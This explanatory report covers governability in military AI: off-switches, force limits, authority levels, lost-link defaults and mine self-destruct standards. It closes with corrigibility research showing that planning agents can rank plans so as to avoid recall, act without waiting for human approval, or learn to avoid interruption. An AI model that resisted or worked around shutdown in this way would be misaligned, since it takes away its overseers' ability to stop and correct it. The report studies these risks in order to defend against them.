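# Governability of military AI: off-switches, limits on force and levels of delegated authority

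## What makes a military AI system governable?

A military AI system is governable if people can detect unintended behaviour, stop the system and keep its actions within set bounds. Defence ministries use the term, along with others such as reliability and traceability, to describe the AI they are willing to field, from maintenance software to weapons. Governability matters most for weapons because nobody can undo an attack on the wrong target. Armed forces have three main ways to make a system governable: a means of halting it while it is running, a limit on the force it can use, and a rule about which actions it may take without human approval.

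### From an advisory board to NATO

The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* brought the word "governable" into US defence policy in October 2019. The board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Secretary of Defense, recommended that the department's AI be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. It defined a governable system as one that can detect and avoid unintended harm or disruption. People or machines must also be able to disengage the system (interrupt what it is doing) or deactivate it (switch it off) if it shows "unintended escalatory or other behavior".

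The draft principle that Defense Innovation Board members brought to their October meeting did not specify who or what would switch a system off. Breaking Defense's *Ethical AI For War?* (2019) reports that they amended it that day to read "human or automated disengagement or deactivation". Danny Hillis, a board member who builds AI systems, had pressed for the word "human". Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks 'off switch' to keep rogue AI in check* quotes his reason: such systems find "very tricky ways around the rules I try to put on them". Milo Medin of Google wanted the automated shutoff to be simple. He told reporters that an ordinary program with fixed if-then rules could monitor the less predictable AI, or that hardware could make certain actions physically impossible, as interrupter gear once kept a fighter's machine gun from firing while a propeller blade was in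 the way. Michael McQuade, another member, said the principle was neutral about who or what holds the switch. It did require a way to detect that a system is doing something unintended, because a switch is of little use without one.

The Defense Innovation Board did not demand that every AI system be capable of complete shutdown. In a footnote in the supporting document to its *AI Principles*, the board reasoned that the Department of Defense already has non-AI systems that it cannot turn off or recall after a certain point (an artillery shell in flight, for example), and that a higher standard for AI could constrain the department. The board also granted in the footnote that concerns about systems learning to disobey commands "are not unreasonable".

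The wording had changed again by the time the department adopted the five principles in February 2020. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* replaces the board's reference to harm or disruption with "unintended consequences" and drops the words "escalatory" and "human or automated". Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who ran the department's Joint AI Center, attributed most of the differences to lawyers, according to Air Force Times' *The Pentagon now has 5 principles for artificial intelligence*.

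The cut left room for two readings. The Arms Control Association's *Pentagon Invests in AI, Issues Principles* states that human operators must be able to stop the system, and that "governable" is the only one of the five principles that addresses unintended and possibly lethal action by autonomous systems. Shanahan described the requirement more loosely in PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*, saying "there has to be a way to disengage or deactivate". A purely automatic cut-out would meet Shanahan's version of the requirement but not the association's.

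NATO (2020) treated governability as a design principle, linking it to technical abilities to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate a system. Its 2021 AI strategy made "governability" one of six principles for its members. Members' AI applications are to allow for "appropriate human-machine interaction", for detecting and avoiding unintended consequences, and for taking steps "such as disengagement or deactivation" when a system misbehaves. The reference to human-machine interaction restores a role for people, though a loosely defined one, and "such as" makes switching off one possible response among several. NATO restated the six principles when it revised the strategy. Mishra, Pandey and colleagues (2025) noted in *Code, Command, and Conflict* that Britain and India have published similar principles, while China has formalised none.

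The Pentagon has adopted principles for responsible AI but has not fully carried them out. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) describes an audit by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's watchdog, which found that 29 of the 64 efforts in the department's responsible-AI plan were still incomplete in April 2026. In February 2026, the office in charge had filled three of its ten authorised posts. Officials also acknowledge that AI projects do not always closely follow the department's guidelines, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

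### Fifty drones and the people who command them

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. This definition follows a 2012 US directive, since revised. A weapon that an operator can override still counts if it does not need further human input, and it does not have to contain AI. The Defense Innovation Board placed two cancelled American anti-radar drones of the 1980s under the definition and named the Israeli Harpy and Harop as their modern counterparts. The Harpy and Harop are loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target and then dive into it.

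An engagement is one use of force by a weapon against one target or group of targets. An unintended engagement strikes people or objects that the operators did not mean to attack. Whether soldiers may open fire depends on the chain of command, which is the line of authority from political leaders through senior officers to junior ones, and on the rules of engagement, which are orders on when, where and against whom a force may use weapons. Autonomy fits into this structure because it is also a form of delegation. The Defense Science Board, another Pentagon advisory body, described it in 2016 as the result of delegating a decision to an entity with authority to "take action within specific boundaries". Both a lieutenant and a drone can be given such authority, but a lieutenant, unlike a drone, will usually notice when orders no longer fit the situation and ask about them.

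A hypothetical case shows how these elements interact. A brigade commander wants to open a route for aircraft and orders a battery to search a marked area, 30 kilometres by 20, for air-defence radars. The battery has 50 drones, each with one warhead and two hours of flight time. A drone destroys itself along with whatever it hits. A planning program at the battery's command post assigns each drone a strip to search and reassigns the strips as reports come in. The enemy is jamming radio signals, so contact with each drone is intermittent. A small civilian airport with its own radar lies inside the northern edge of the area.

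People's say over each attack is usually described in terms of a loop, and Human Rights Watch gave these terms widely cited definitions in 2012. With a human in the loop, the drones find radars but attack each one only after a person has approved it. With a human on the loop, the drones attack by themselves while a supervisor watches and can override them. With humans out of the loop, the drones select and attack targets with no human input, and after launch the battery can neither approve nor prevent an attack.

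In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) objects that whether a person is in the loop depends on where one draws it. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the process is driving the car, but merely on it if the process is keeping a distance from the car ahead. The same problem arises here, because the battery commander who chose the area and pressed the launch button helped decide to attack radars but did not choose this particular one. Asking the question about a single engagement removes most of the ambiguity, but it doesn't address DiNapoli's other complaint, that the loop has no threshold for how good the human's involvement must be. A person who approves fifty targets in a minute is formally in the loop. In *Context Appropriate Human Involvement Across the AI System Lifecycle*, Boardman and McNeish call this danger "nominal human control", in which a military includes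 people to satisfy policy but they lack the time, understanding or means to affect what happens.

Live supervision may also be impossible. Boardman and McNeish, who work at the British defence ministry's research laboratory, list the obstacles: an enemy or the weather cuts communications, the system must respond faster than a person can, there are more machines than supervisors can follow, or the information is too complex to take in. The battery could face at least two of these in a single afternoon. (Experiments are needed to show how well supervisors do when none of them applies.) When live supervision isn't possible, people have to exercise control earlier, through decisions in the chain of command about where, when and how to use the system, and through abort criteria that the battery loads before launch.

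### What can go wrong

The Defense Innovation Board assumed that AI systems will fail, and expected some to "fail in surprising ways". Its examples included enemy manipulation, influences the designers had left out of their model, systems that modify themselves, and breakdowns between people and machines. For the fifty drones, it helps to separate five kinds of failure because the remedies differ.

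Misidentification is the simplest mistake. For example, a drone might detect an airport's radar and classify it as part of a missile battery, though a person looking at the same spot would see a runway. The board observed that such AI mistakes can look "dumb" beside human ones, and cited an image classifier that confused a turtle with a rifle.

A software fault may have nothing to do with recognising targets. For example, an update might swap two coordinates and send fifty drones to search the wrong area. Because the drones all run the same program, they would all make the same error at once, which fifty human pilots would be unlikely to do.

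The enemy also has reason to cause failures on purpose. Cheap transmitters that imitate an air-defence radar can draw drones into an empty field or towards a school. A hacker might feed the drones false positions or forge commands from the battery.

Drift from the commander's intent is harder to spot because nothing has broken. Friendly troops may reach the northern edge an hour early and switch on a radar that now falls within the drones' orders, although nobody wants it attacked. Or the planning program, told to silence as many radars as possible, may send drones after small, harmless ones because they are easy to find, and leave alone the missile battery that the aircraft will meet. Hillis's remark about tricky ways around the rules concerns this kind of failure.

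The last kind requires two automated systems. When drones approach, the enemy's air-defence network switches on more radars, and the planning program responds by sending more drones. Within minutes, both sides have committed weapons without any commander deciding to do so. The board called the extreme version a "flash war", after the "flash crash" in financial markets. It can happen even when each system does exactly what its designers wanted, and the board doubted that testers could ever cover all the ways a large set of interacting systems might behave.

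### Off-switch, force limit, authority level

An off-switch is any means by which a person can halt, abort or deactivate a system after someone has activated it. It is the only one of the three mechanisms that does not depend on anyone having foreseen the problem. If the drones turn towards the airport, the battery commander can recall them without knowing whether the cause is a bug, a decoy or a forged command. The commander can also recall them for reasons that did not exist at launch, such as a ceasefire. But someone has to notice the problem, decide to intervene and get the signal through the jamming before the first drone dives.

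A force limit restricts what a system may attack, where, for how long, with what weapon and how many times. The battery commander might launch only twelve of the fifty drones and hold the rest until the brigade orders more. That cap still applies if the radio fails and nobody is watching. If the shared software has a fault, the worst case is twelve wrong attacks instead of fifty. But the limit does not prevent wrong attacks within its bounds. It protects the airport only if the person who drew the search area knew the airport was there and excluded it.

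Authority levels are a ranked scheme that sets which actions a system may take alone and which need a named person's approval. The drones might search and track without approval, attack radars in open country on the battery commander's standing permission, and need the brigade commander's consent to attack anything within two kilometres of buildings. The brigade commander would then have to approve any attack on the airport's radar, and could first ask what it was. Neither a recall signal nor a cap on numbers guarantees that someone will judge a particular target before the attack, or settles who is accountable for it afterwards. Approval takes time and requires a working radio link, so someone must decide beforehand what a drone does when it cannot reach the person whose approval it needs.

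The American and NATO wordings cover detection and stopping, but not limits on force or levels of authority. Those come from ordinary command practice, and they matter more as live contact weakens. Once the drones are beyond reach, the battery that launched them can no longer switch them off and depends on the permissions and limits it set before launch. It may also have self-deactivation as a backup, a built-in mechanism that makes a weapon harmless after a set time or event, without a human command.

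### Neither accuracy nor lawfulness

A system's governability is separate from its accuracy, which is how often it is right. Suppose each of the fifty drones identifies its target correctly 98 per cent of the time and all fifty attack. On average, one will hit the wrong target (50 × 0.02 = 1), and if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong attack is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 per cent. The errors are unlikely to be independent, because any feature of the airport's radar that misleads one drone will probably mislead others. Governability concerns what people can do about the attacks that go wrong, so an inaccurate system that stops on command is more governable than an accurate one that nobody can reach. Both the Defense Innovation Board and NATO accordingly put testing and assurance under a separate principle, reliability.

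Lawfulness is also separate from governability. NATO lists it as its own principle, and the board treated the law of war, the international law governing the conduct of armed conflict, as a framework that already bound the department before anyone wrote principles for AI. That law requires commanders to decide in good faith on the information available to them at the time. An unintended engagement is therefore not automatically a crime, and a commander who took feasible precautions and had no way of knowing about the airport may have acted lawfully. Governability does not guarantee lawful use either. A commander who deliberately sends fully governable drones against a hospital commits a war crime, even if the drones stay inside their area, keep to their limits and would turn back if ordered.

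## How is a weapon stopped after it has been activated?

An order to stop has to pass through a chain of people and machines, and the weapon keeps going if any part of the chain fails. *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (Frankel, 1990) describes this chain for nuclear missiles. Frankel wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to be able to destroy their own missiles in flight after an accidental or unauthorised launch. Someone would have to detect the launch, pass the information to a control centre, decide to abort, transmit a coded signal to the missile and tell the threatened country what was happening. The two governments had promised in 1971 to make every effort to render such a weapon harmless, but by 1990 the United States had deployed no means of doing so. The battery with fifty drones needs a similar chain that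 works much faster.

### From noticing to obeying

Faults are easier to notice with missiles than with drones. Early-warning satellites detect a ballistic missile's hot exhaust, and any launch that nobody ordered is a fault. (Cruise missiles give off too little infrared, so Frankel suggested that they carry a small transmitter to signal their launch.) But the battery commander meant to launch the drones, and the fault lies in what one of them attacks an hour later. A drone diving at the airport's radar looks like any other drone diving at a radar until someone checks its position against a map or looks at its camera picture. Faults in planning software can be even harder to see. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, warn that models that advise commanders may drift over time in ways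 operators cannot detect.

The person who notices must be willing and entitled to act. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that users often defer to flawed recommendations, especially under time pressure or when it is unclear who has the authority to intervene. Frankel gave the authority to destroy a missile to whoever could authorise its launch, and wanted launching and destroying kept separate at every lower level. That makes sense when a mistaken stop would lose part of a nuclear deterrent. The battery would lose only a drone or a few minutes, so it can let any operator call a halt and leave the decision to resume with the commander.

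The order then travels by radio. Drones beyond the horizon need a relay, such as a satellite or another aircraft, and the relay can fail too. Frankel calculated that a satellite in a high orbit would need only about 12 watts to send fifty different codes to missiles, repeating each one six times within ten minutes. The calculation accounts for ordinary receiver noise but not for jamming, and an enemy transmitter much nearer the drones could drown out such a weak signal.

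When a signal does arrive, the drone has to establish that it is genuine. In Frankel's design, the missile compares the incoming number with one stored on board. This can fail in mundane ways: the battery may have changed its codes after the drone took off, or the drone's clock may have slipped so that its receiver opens at the wrong moment. Finally, the drone has to carry out the order. If the computer that handles stop orders is the one that has crashed, a genuine order achieves nothing, which is a good reason to build the shutoff as a separate and simpler device, as Medin proposed. (Whether a program that makes its own plans would cooperate is a different problem.)

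The commander also needs to know that the order worked. Frankel considered disarming the warhead in flight, the cheapest and simplest method, but the country in the missile's path could not see that it was safe and might retaliate. He therefore wanted the warhead destroyed in a way that others could observe. One option was to set it off at very low yield far above the earth, where satellites could detect the X-rays. The battery's operators have a similar problem on a smaller scale. A drone that stops transmitting near the airport may have turned away, crashed or kept diving, and without an acknowledgement they have to repeat the order and warn the airport anyway.

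### Different orders under one name

"Kill switch" is used loosely in public debate. In *Wartime Kill Switch*, Open to Debate (2025) used it for a mechanism that shuts down or overrides an autonomous weapon, and also asked whether people should always pilot such systems remotely. For the battery, at least six orders would count as an off-switch, and they leave the drones in very different states.

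| Order | What happens | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hold fire | The drone keeps searching but starts no new attack | A drone that is already diving carries on |
| Abort | The drone breaks off an attack in progress | It may select the same wrong target again |
| Recall | The drone flies back to the battery | It may lack the fuel, or a safe way to land with a live warhead |
| Deactivate | The warhead or the whole drone stops working | The airframe comes down somewhere, and the enemy may recover it |
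| Self-destruct | The drone blows itself up | Fragments fall on whatever is below |
| Return to earlier software | An older version replaces the faulty one | The older version may not suit present conditions |

A commander who suspects a fault but doesn't know its cause would probably order all the drones to hold fire and abort any attack under way. Both orders are reversible, so a false alarm does little harm. Self-destruction ends the danger from a drone that no longer responds to steering, but over a town the falling debris might do as much harm as the mistaken attack.

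Returning to earlier software is too slow to stop a drone in mid-dive. It can remove a fault introduced by an update, such as two swapped coordinates, but it doesn't help when the problem comes from a change in the surroundings. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe targeting models that work where their developers tested them and degrade quickly elsewhere, and an older version may well degrade in the same way. Someone also has to check that the older version still works with the current maps and sensors. There is no settled standard for how much checking a change of version requires. US Directive 3000.09 calls for review after model updates but, as Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out, does not define which updates are "substantial" enough to need it.

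### The last moment for an abort

Every weapon has a point after which nobody can call it off. For an ordinary artillery shell, that is the moment of firing. For a loitering munition, it can be much closer to impact. The operator of a Harop picks out a target on a video picture, and the munition tracks it and dives. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023), a study of 24 such weapons, quotes the Harop's maker, Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), as saying that the operator can abort the attack and try again with the same munition. IAI's current brochure, *HAROP* (2025), also lists an "attack and abort capability". Many other manufacturers advertise a "wave-off" for use if, for example, a civilian enters the area after the operator has chosen a target. Operators can also recover some types unexploded.

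The time available to abort an attack depends on the dive. Suppose a drone starts 1,000 metres above its target and descends at 100 metres per second, hitting it after ten seconds. If the drone needs the last 200 metres to pull out, the order must take effect two seconds before impact. If sending and checking the order takes another second, the operator has 10 − 2 − 1 = 7 seconds from the start of the dive to see the mistake and press the button. These numbers are illustrative, but a slower relay or a faster dive would always shorten the interval. If the drone can abort in ways other than climbing, a weaker remedy may remain after the seven seconds. Steering into an empty field can take less height than climbing away, and disarming the warhead takes almost none.

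Much of the public information about late aborts comes from the companies that sell these weapons. Bode and Watts could not verify whether and when the Harpy and Harop run autonomously rather than under an operator's control, which matters because an abort button is of little use if nobody is watching. According to a 2023 post on the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross, most makers say that humans control the release of force, but some hint that their munitions could attack without human intervention.

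### When the link goes quiet

A drone usually can't determine whether its radio has gone silent because of a hill, a broken antenna or a jammer. The designer therefore has to choose how many seconds of silence count as a lost link and whether the drone should then continue, loiter, return or disarm.

A drone that continues after losing its link can still complete its mission, which makes jamming less worthwhile as a defence. But if the drone has selected the airport's radar, it will attack it with nobody able to intervene. An enemy could even set out decoys near a school and jam the link so that the operators cannot stop the drone from attacking them.

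Loitering gives the link time to recover, but a jammer can keep the drones circling until their two hours of fuel run out, and the designer still has to decide what happens then. If the drones return instead, the battery may be able to use them again, but one jammer could send the whole force home and the enemy might follow them to the battery. Disarming protects the airport best, but it also gives the enemy a very cheap defence, because a radio transmitter can make all fifty drones fall unarmed.

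The Harpy has a documented default for a related problem, the loss of its target's signal. Bode and Watts report that if the radar it is homing on shuts down, the Harpy can automatically break off the attack and go back to loitering. A radar crew can save itself by switching off, but Forces News' *Loitering Munitions* explains that a Harpy overhead can attack any radar as soon as it comes on again, so the air defences have to stay shut down. For an attacker who wants to get aircraft through, a silent radar is nearly as good as a destroyed one, so the attacker loses little when the Harpy loiters, whereas a drone sent to destroy a bridge achieves nothing by circling.

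IAI advertises the Harop as immune to jamming of satellite navigation, which helps the munition stay on course. An abort order uses a different signal, so this immunity does not guarantee that the order will reach the munition.

Giving a drone a single default response for the whole flight when it loses contact with its operator is probably a mistake. Before it has found a target, it can loiter for a few minutes and then return without much loss. After a person has approved a particular target, continuing at least carries out that person's decision, although the information behind it is getting older. If the drone has chosen its own target near buildings, disarming is safer. An enemy who learns these rules can time the jamming to trigger whichever response suits them best. Armed forces therefore have a reason to keep the rules secret, which makes them harder for outsiders to check.

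### An off-switch the enemy can press

The US Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's land-based nuclear missiles in the Cold War, rejected off-switches for fear that the enemy would use them. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* recounts that missiles on test flights usually carried explosives that could be detonated remotely if they flew off course. The command refused to add these to operational missiles in case the Soviets found a way to detonate them all in midflight. General Power, who led the command, argued that any recall or self-destruct mechanism would give knowledgeable agents a way to "dud" the weapon. The worry was reasonable, since a stop channel would be an obvious target. Futter's *The Dangers of Using Cyberattacks to Counter Nuclear Threats* (2016) describes how US officials were themselves considering cyberattacks on enemy missiles and their command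 systems in 2016.

Frankel replies that an enemy would be unlikely to guess the stop code if it were a random string of 32 ones and zeros, which has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, possible values. If the receiver accepts 100 tries before it closes, the chance of guessing the code is about one in 43 million. Intercepting one code doesn't help an enemy work out the next, because each is random and unrelated to the last. When the missile crew changes the code, it sends the new one combined with a second random number known only to the crew and the control centre, so an eavesdropper picks up a meaningless string.

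Theft is a greater danger than guessing. Frankel proposed storing codes at separate sites and splitting a single code into pieces, so that a thief would have to break into several places. He also proposed a "disable code" that would permanently turn off the missile's destruct circuit. The control centre could send it once a president had irrevocably decided to attack, and a stolen stop code would then no longer work. This answers Power's objection, but only by removing the off-switch. It also creates another code that must be protected, because a rogue officer who stole it could prevent anyone from stopping an unauthorised launch.

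Frankel concluded that there was no "scientific, cryptographic, or logical basis" for rejecting such controls on national security grounds. That was too confident, since he conceded that no general principle could reduce the risk of espionage to zero, and a code's security depends on the computers that store and check it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation cites a Pentagon report that found significant vulnerabilities to cyberattack in almost every US weapons programme tested in fiscal year 2014. Retired submarine commanders whom Frankel consulted raised the more practical objection that an extra mechanism makes a weapon more complex and less reliable.

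The case against a stop channel is weaker for drones. Many loitering munitions already have a two-way datalink through which operators direct them to targets, so an enemy who breaks into it could redirect them as well as stop them. An enemy who forged an order on a separate, stop-only channel could waste the mission but not redirect the warhead. Losing one drone is also less serious than losing every missile at once, which Power's command feared. Bode and Watts estimate that a Switchblade 300, a small American loitering munition, costs around $50,000. The battery should still give each drone its own code so that one stolen code can't stop all fifty.

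A timer can disable a weapon after a set period without relying on a radio signal that an enemy could jam or forge.

### Mines that disable themselves

Landmines are the main precedent for such timers. The United Nations' *Amended Protocol II* (1996) to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons sets figures for how reliable these timers must be. It covers both mines that blow themselves up and mines that merely become inoperable. It uses "self-deactivating" narrowly, for a munition that stops working when an essential component such as a battery runs out.

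Any anti-personnel mine that artillery or aircraft deliver must have a self-destruct mechanism and a backup that deactivates the mine when its battery runs out. No more than 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still function as a mine after 120 days. If the two mechanisms fail independently, the backup may fail in at most 1 per cent of mines (0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001), a tenth of the failure rate allowed for the self-destruct mechanism.

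Anti-personnel mines that soldiers lay by hand must meet the same standard unless they are in a marked, fenced and monitored area. The rules for anti-vehicle mines are looser. Those delivered from a distance need a self-destruct or similar mechanism, with a backup, only "to the extent feasible", and the protocol gives no percentages for them. States could delay compliance for older anti-personnel mines by up to nine years. The protocol has been in force since December 1998 and has 107 parties, according to the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines*. A United Nations paper records that the length of a mine's active life was among the most controversial issues when delegates tried to agree on further rules for anti-vehicle mines in 2006.

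Self-destruct timers have failed much more often in war than in tests. *U.S. Use of Land Mines in the Persian Gulf War*, a report by the congressional watchdog GAO, examined American mines used in 1991, five years before the protocol set its figures. US forces reported using about 118,000 mines, all with self-destruct timers of 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. The defence department put the mechanism's reliability at 99.99 per cent, which implies about 12 failures. A contractor that cleared one of seven sectors of the Kuwaiti battlefield reported 1,977 failures there.

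The Department of Defense (2004) disputed the contractor's count in its reply to GAO, noting that the company had reported 746 failed mines of one type when American forces had fired only 432 of that type. This discrepancy is serious, but excluding those 746 still leaves 1,231 failures in a single sector, about 1 per cent of all the mines used and roughly a hundred times the official rate. The Army's 1998 field manual gives a self-destruct failure rate of 2 to 5 per cent. Officials who doubted the contractor's data gave GAO no alternative figures.

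The department ran too many tests for a small sample to explain the gap. Over 14 years, it tested almost 67,000 mines at a proving ground and found none live afterwards. When there are no failures in n independent trials, we can be 95 per cent confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/n, which here is about 1 in 22,000. The result is strong evidence about mines on a proving ground but weak evidence about mines that aircraft scatter over a battlefield. Department experts suggested that some of the mines in Kuwait had malfunctioned, that troops had misused them, or that US forces had used many more than they reported.

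Cluster bomblets also appear to fail more often in combat than in tests. Norwegian People's Aid's *M85* (2007) studied a bomblet with a self-destruct mechanism that had failed slightly more than 1 per cent of the time in Norwegian tests, but probably around 10 per cent of the time in combat. Norwegian People's Aid's *Notice of Re-release* adds that complex self-destruct mechanisms can make the remaining duds less predictable and so more dangerous to clear.

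A failure rate of 2 to 5 per cent would satisfy the protocol's 10 per cent limit, which relies on the battery running flat to disable the mines that fail. But a mine with a flat battery still contains explosive. Some of the contractor's staff believed they had seen American mines explode in Kuwait with no apparent trigger more than a year after the war, and speculated that the desert heat had set them off. Disposal teams wait 22 days, half as long again as the longest timer, before they deal with such mines, and then normally blow them up from a distance.

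The standard may soon matter more. MAG's *2026 Clearing the Mines report out now* (2026) notes that some European states have withdrawn from the separate Mine Ban Treaty, which prohibits anti-personnel mines outright. The protocol's timer rules would still bind those that remain in it. Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026) reports that new use, production and acquisition of anti-personnel mines contributed to at least 6,929 deaths and injuries in 2025, the highest annual total since 2020.

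A timer would be a useful backup for the fifty drones. It could keep a drone that lands unexploded in a field from killing a farmer a month later. But it would not protect the airport, because the drones have to stay armed for the whole two hours and a mistaken attack takes seconds.

### Switching off a defence under attack

Stopping a weapon isn't always safe, particularly if it was protecting somebody. A ship's automatic guns might fire at a friendly helicopter while four missiles are approaching. If the guns have an 80 per cent chance of stopping each missile, the captain can expect 0.8 hits with the guns on (4 × 0.2) and four with them off. Leaving them on would have to cause more than three further disasters of similar size before switching them off became the better choice. An hour earlier, with no missiles in the air, switching them off would have been the better choice, because anything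 the guns targeted was probably a mistake. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a case of that kind, in which a system patrolling a tense border misreads warning shots as an attack and returns fire.

An enemy can exploit a cautious crew by using decoys or false fault signals to make it shut down its radar, the same effect as a Harpy circling overhead. Lost-link defaults also need rethinking, because an attacker could clear a path by jamming guns that disarm when they lose contact.

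A defensive system therefore needs commands that restrict it without shutting it down completely. The crew might block fire in the sector where friendly aircraft are flying, require a person to approve each shot, or shut down one faulty gun while the others cover for it. These options leave some protection in place, but the crew has to work out what is wrong while missiles are still coming in.

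## Why would an AI system that plans for itself accept being stopped?

A genuine stop order may achieve little if the machine that receives it has planned for it. A missile's seeker, the unit that locates the target and steers towards it, can't do this. It has no internal model of the operator or the abort command, so it can't choose a flight path in order to influence either. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, call it straightforward to make simple agents shut down at the press of a button. The difficulty begins with systems capable enough to treat the button as something their actions can influence.

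The planning program at the battery's command post could be such a system. Suppose it scores plans by the expected number of radars silenced: 20 if the mission runs its course, and 8 if the commander recalls the drones halfway. With a 25 per cent chance of recall, a plan scores 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 8 = 17. An otherwise identical plan with a 5 per cent chance of recall scores 19.4. The program would still rank the second plan higher if that plan silenced two fewer radars in either case, although nobody gave the program the goal of staying in operation.

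Thornley proved in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) that, under some innocuous-seeming conditions, agents will often try to prevent or cause the pressing of a shutdown button. The more patient the agent (the more weight it gives to later results), the more it will sacrifice to do so. A program that manages a campaign for weeks has much more future at stake than a drone with two hours of fuel.

### The off-switch game

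In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) quote their co-author Stuart Russell's summary of the problem: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". They looked for conditions under which a machine would leave its off-switch alone. Their machine tries to maximise U, the benefit of an action to a human, but is uncertain what U is. It can act at once, which is worth E[U], the average of U under the machine's beliefs. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human's decision. A human who knows U and never errs will permit the action only if it is beneficial, so waiting is worth E[max(U,0)], the same average with every negative value replaced by zero. Waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better if the machine assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of U.

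Suppose a drone has found a radar. It estimates an 80 per cent chance that an attack would help (U = +10) and a 20 per cent chance that the radar belongs to an airport (U = −30). Attacking without waiting has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2. Waiting for a perfect supervisor has an expected utility of 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8, because the supervisor blocks the bad attack. By the drone's own estimates, leaving the off-switch working is therefore better by 6.

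Real supervisors make mistakes. If the supervisor gives the wrong answer at rate e, the machine's expected payoff from waiting is 8(1 − e) from good attacks and −6e from bad ones, a total of 8 − 14e. Waiting is no better than acting once e reaches 3/7, or about 43 per cent. Any loss caused by waiting must also be subtracted, so the machine waits only if that loss is below 6 − 14e.

| Supervisor's error rate | Value of waiting, before its cost | Cost above which the machine acts |
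|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| 10% | 6.6 | 4.6 |
| 20% | 5.2 | 3.2 |
| 30% | 3.8 | 1.8 |
| 43% (3/7) | 2.0 | 0 |

The table assumes both kinds of mistake are equally common. A supervisor who approves everything never blocks a good attack, but waiting is then worth exactly 2, the same as acting, so any delay makes acting the better choice. The nominal human control that Boardman and McNeish warn about would therefore also remove the machine's incentive to wait for approval.

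Overconfidence has a similar effect. If the drone has mistaken the airport's radar for a missile battery and is certain that U = +10, acting is worth 10 and waiting is worth 10(1 − e), so any chance of human error favours acting. *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) gives a general threshold for a machine whose beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The machine waits if the size of μ is no more than σ²/2β, where β measures how erratic the human is. Halving σ cuts the threshold to a quarter. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that an underconfident machine is ineffective, so designers can't simply make it as uncertain as possible.

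### Fast combat

In combat, the main drawback of waiting for a supervisor is the delay. Suppose a missile is incoming and the machine loses one point for each second it waits. It will wait at most six seconds for a perfect supervisor, and at most 4.6 seconds for one who errs 10 per cent of the time. The limit falls further if haste also makes the supervisor less accurate.

In the model, the machine is right to act at that point because the human would be better off too. But the machine also estimates the harm from delay. A decoy or a sensor fault that makes a threat look more urgent raises that estimate, and the machine then bypasses the person who might have spotted the error. A commander who wants a person to approve every attack should therefore make approval a fixed condition and accept losing some engagements as a result. Alternatively, the commander can authorise automatic fire against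 a particular threat in advance, which at least leaves the decision with someone accountable.

An AI system can also have reason not to wait for human approval if it expects a rival's system to act. In an example from Agrawal and colleagues, two countries' AI systems detect a threat to undersea cables. Each country gets a payoff of 6 if both systems wait for approval and 3 if both act. If only one acts, its country gets 4 and the other gets 2. Waiting is better if the rival waits (6 against 4), but acting is better if the rival acts (3 against 2). Each system would defer to its own government if it were alone, yet both will act if each expects the other to. The payoffs are invented, so they don't show how often this would happen, but the mechanism resembles the flash war that the Defense Innovation Board feared.

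### What the supervisor knows

The original game assumes that the human knows everything the machine knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops that assumption and finds that even a machine with a perfectly rational supervisor should sometimes act without asking. In one example, a machine has code for deleting files and knows which version of an operating system the code suits, but only the human knows which version is installed. Code for the new version crashes the old one, while code for the old version merely fails on the new one. The pair can expect a payoff of 1 if the machine always asks, and 1.75 if it asks only before running code that might cause a crash.

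A drone and its commander are in a similar position, since the drone has the camera picture and the commander knows about the ceasefire or the troops who arrived early. If the drone could send everything it observes, it could safely leave every decision to a rational commander. But Garber and colleagues prove that merely giving the human more information, or allowing limited communication, can make the machine defer less.

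A machine may also resist shutdown when it can propose actions repeatedly. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, an analysis of the off-switch game on the Alignment Forum, describes a machine that has 100 rounds to propose actions. If the human rejects the first proposal by ordering a shutdown, obeying means losing 99 chances to find something better, so the machine calculates that it should stay on. A third reply, "wait", solves this problem by letting the human reject one action without ending the mission. This is another reason to give the battery separate orders for holding fire and for deactivation. The failures the analysis describes are also fairly mild, since the machine typically pauses or looks for another option and is unlikely to carry out the rejected action.

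*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) raises the more basic objection that a machine might not value learning what people want, or that waiting might not guarantee that it learns this correctly.

### Learning from interruptions

A machine that never reasons about its off-switch can still learn to avoid situations in which people switch it off. Orseau and Armstrong, in *Safely Interruptible Agents*, describe a warehouse robot that learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and when it does, a person shuts the robot down and carries it inside. This lowers the expected reward for fetching a box from 1 to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors, though its owner wanted the boxes fetched. Similarly, if safety officers kept halting exercises near the northern edge of a search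 area, a planning program that learned from those exercises might start to neglect that edge.

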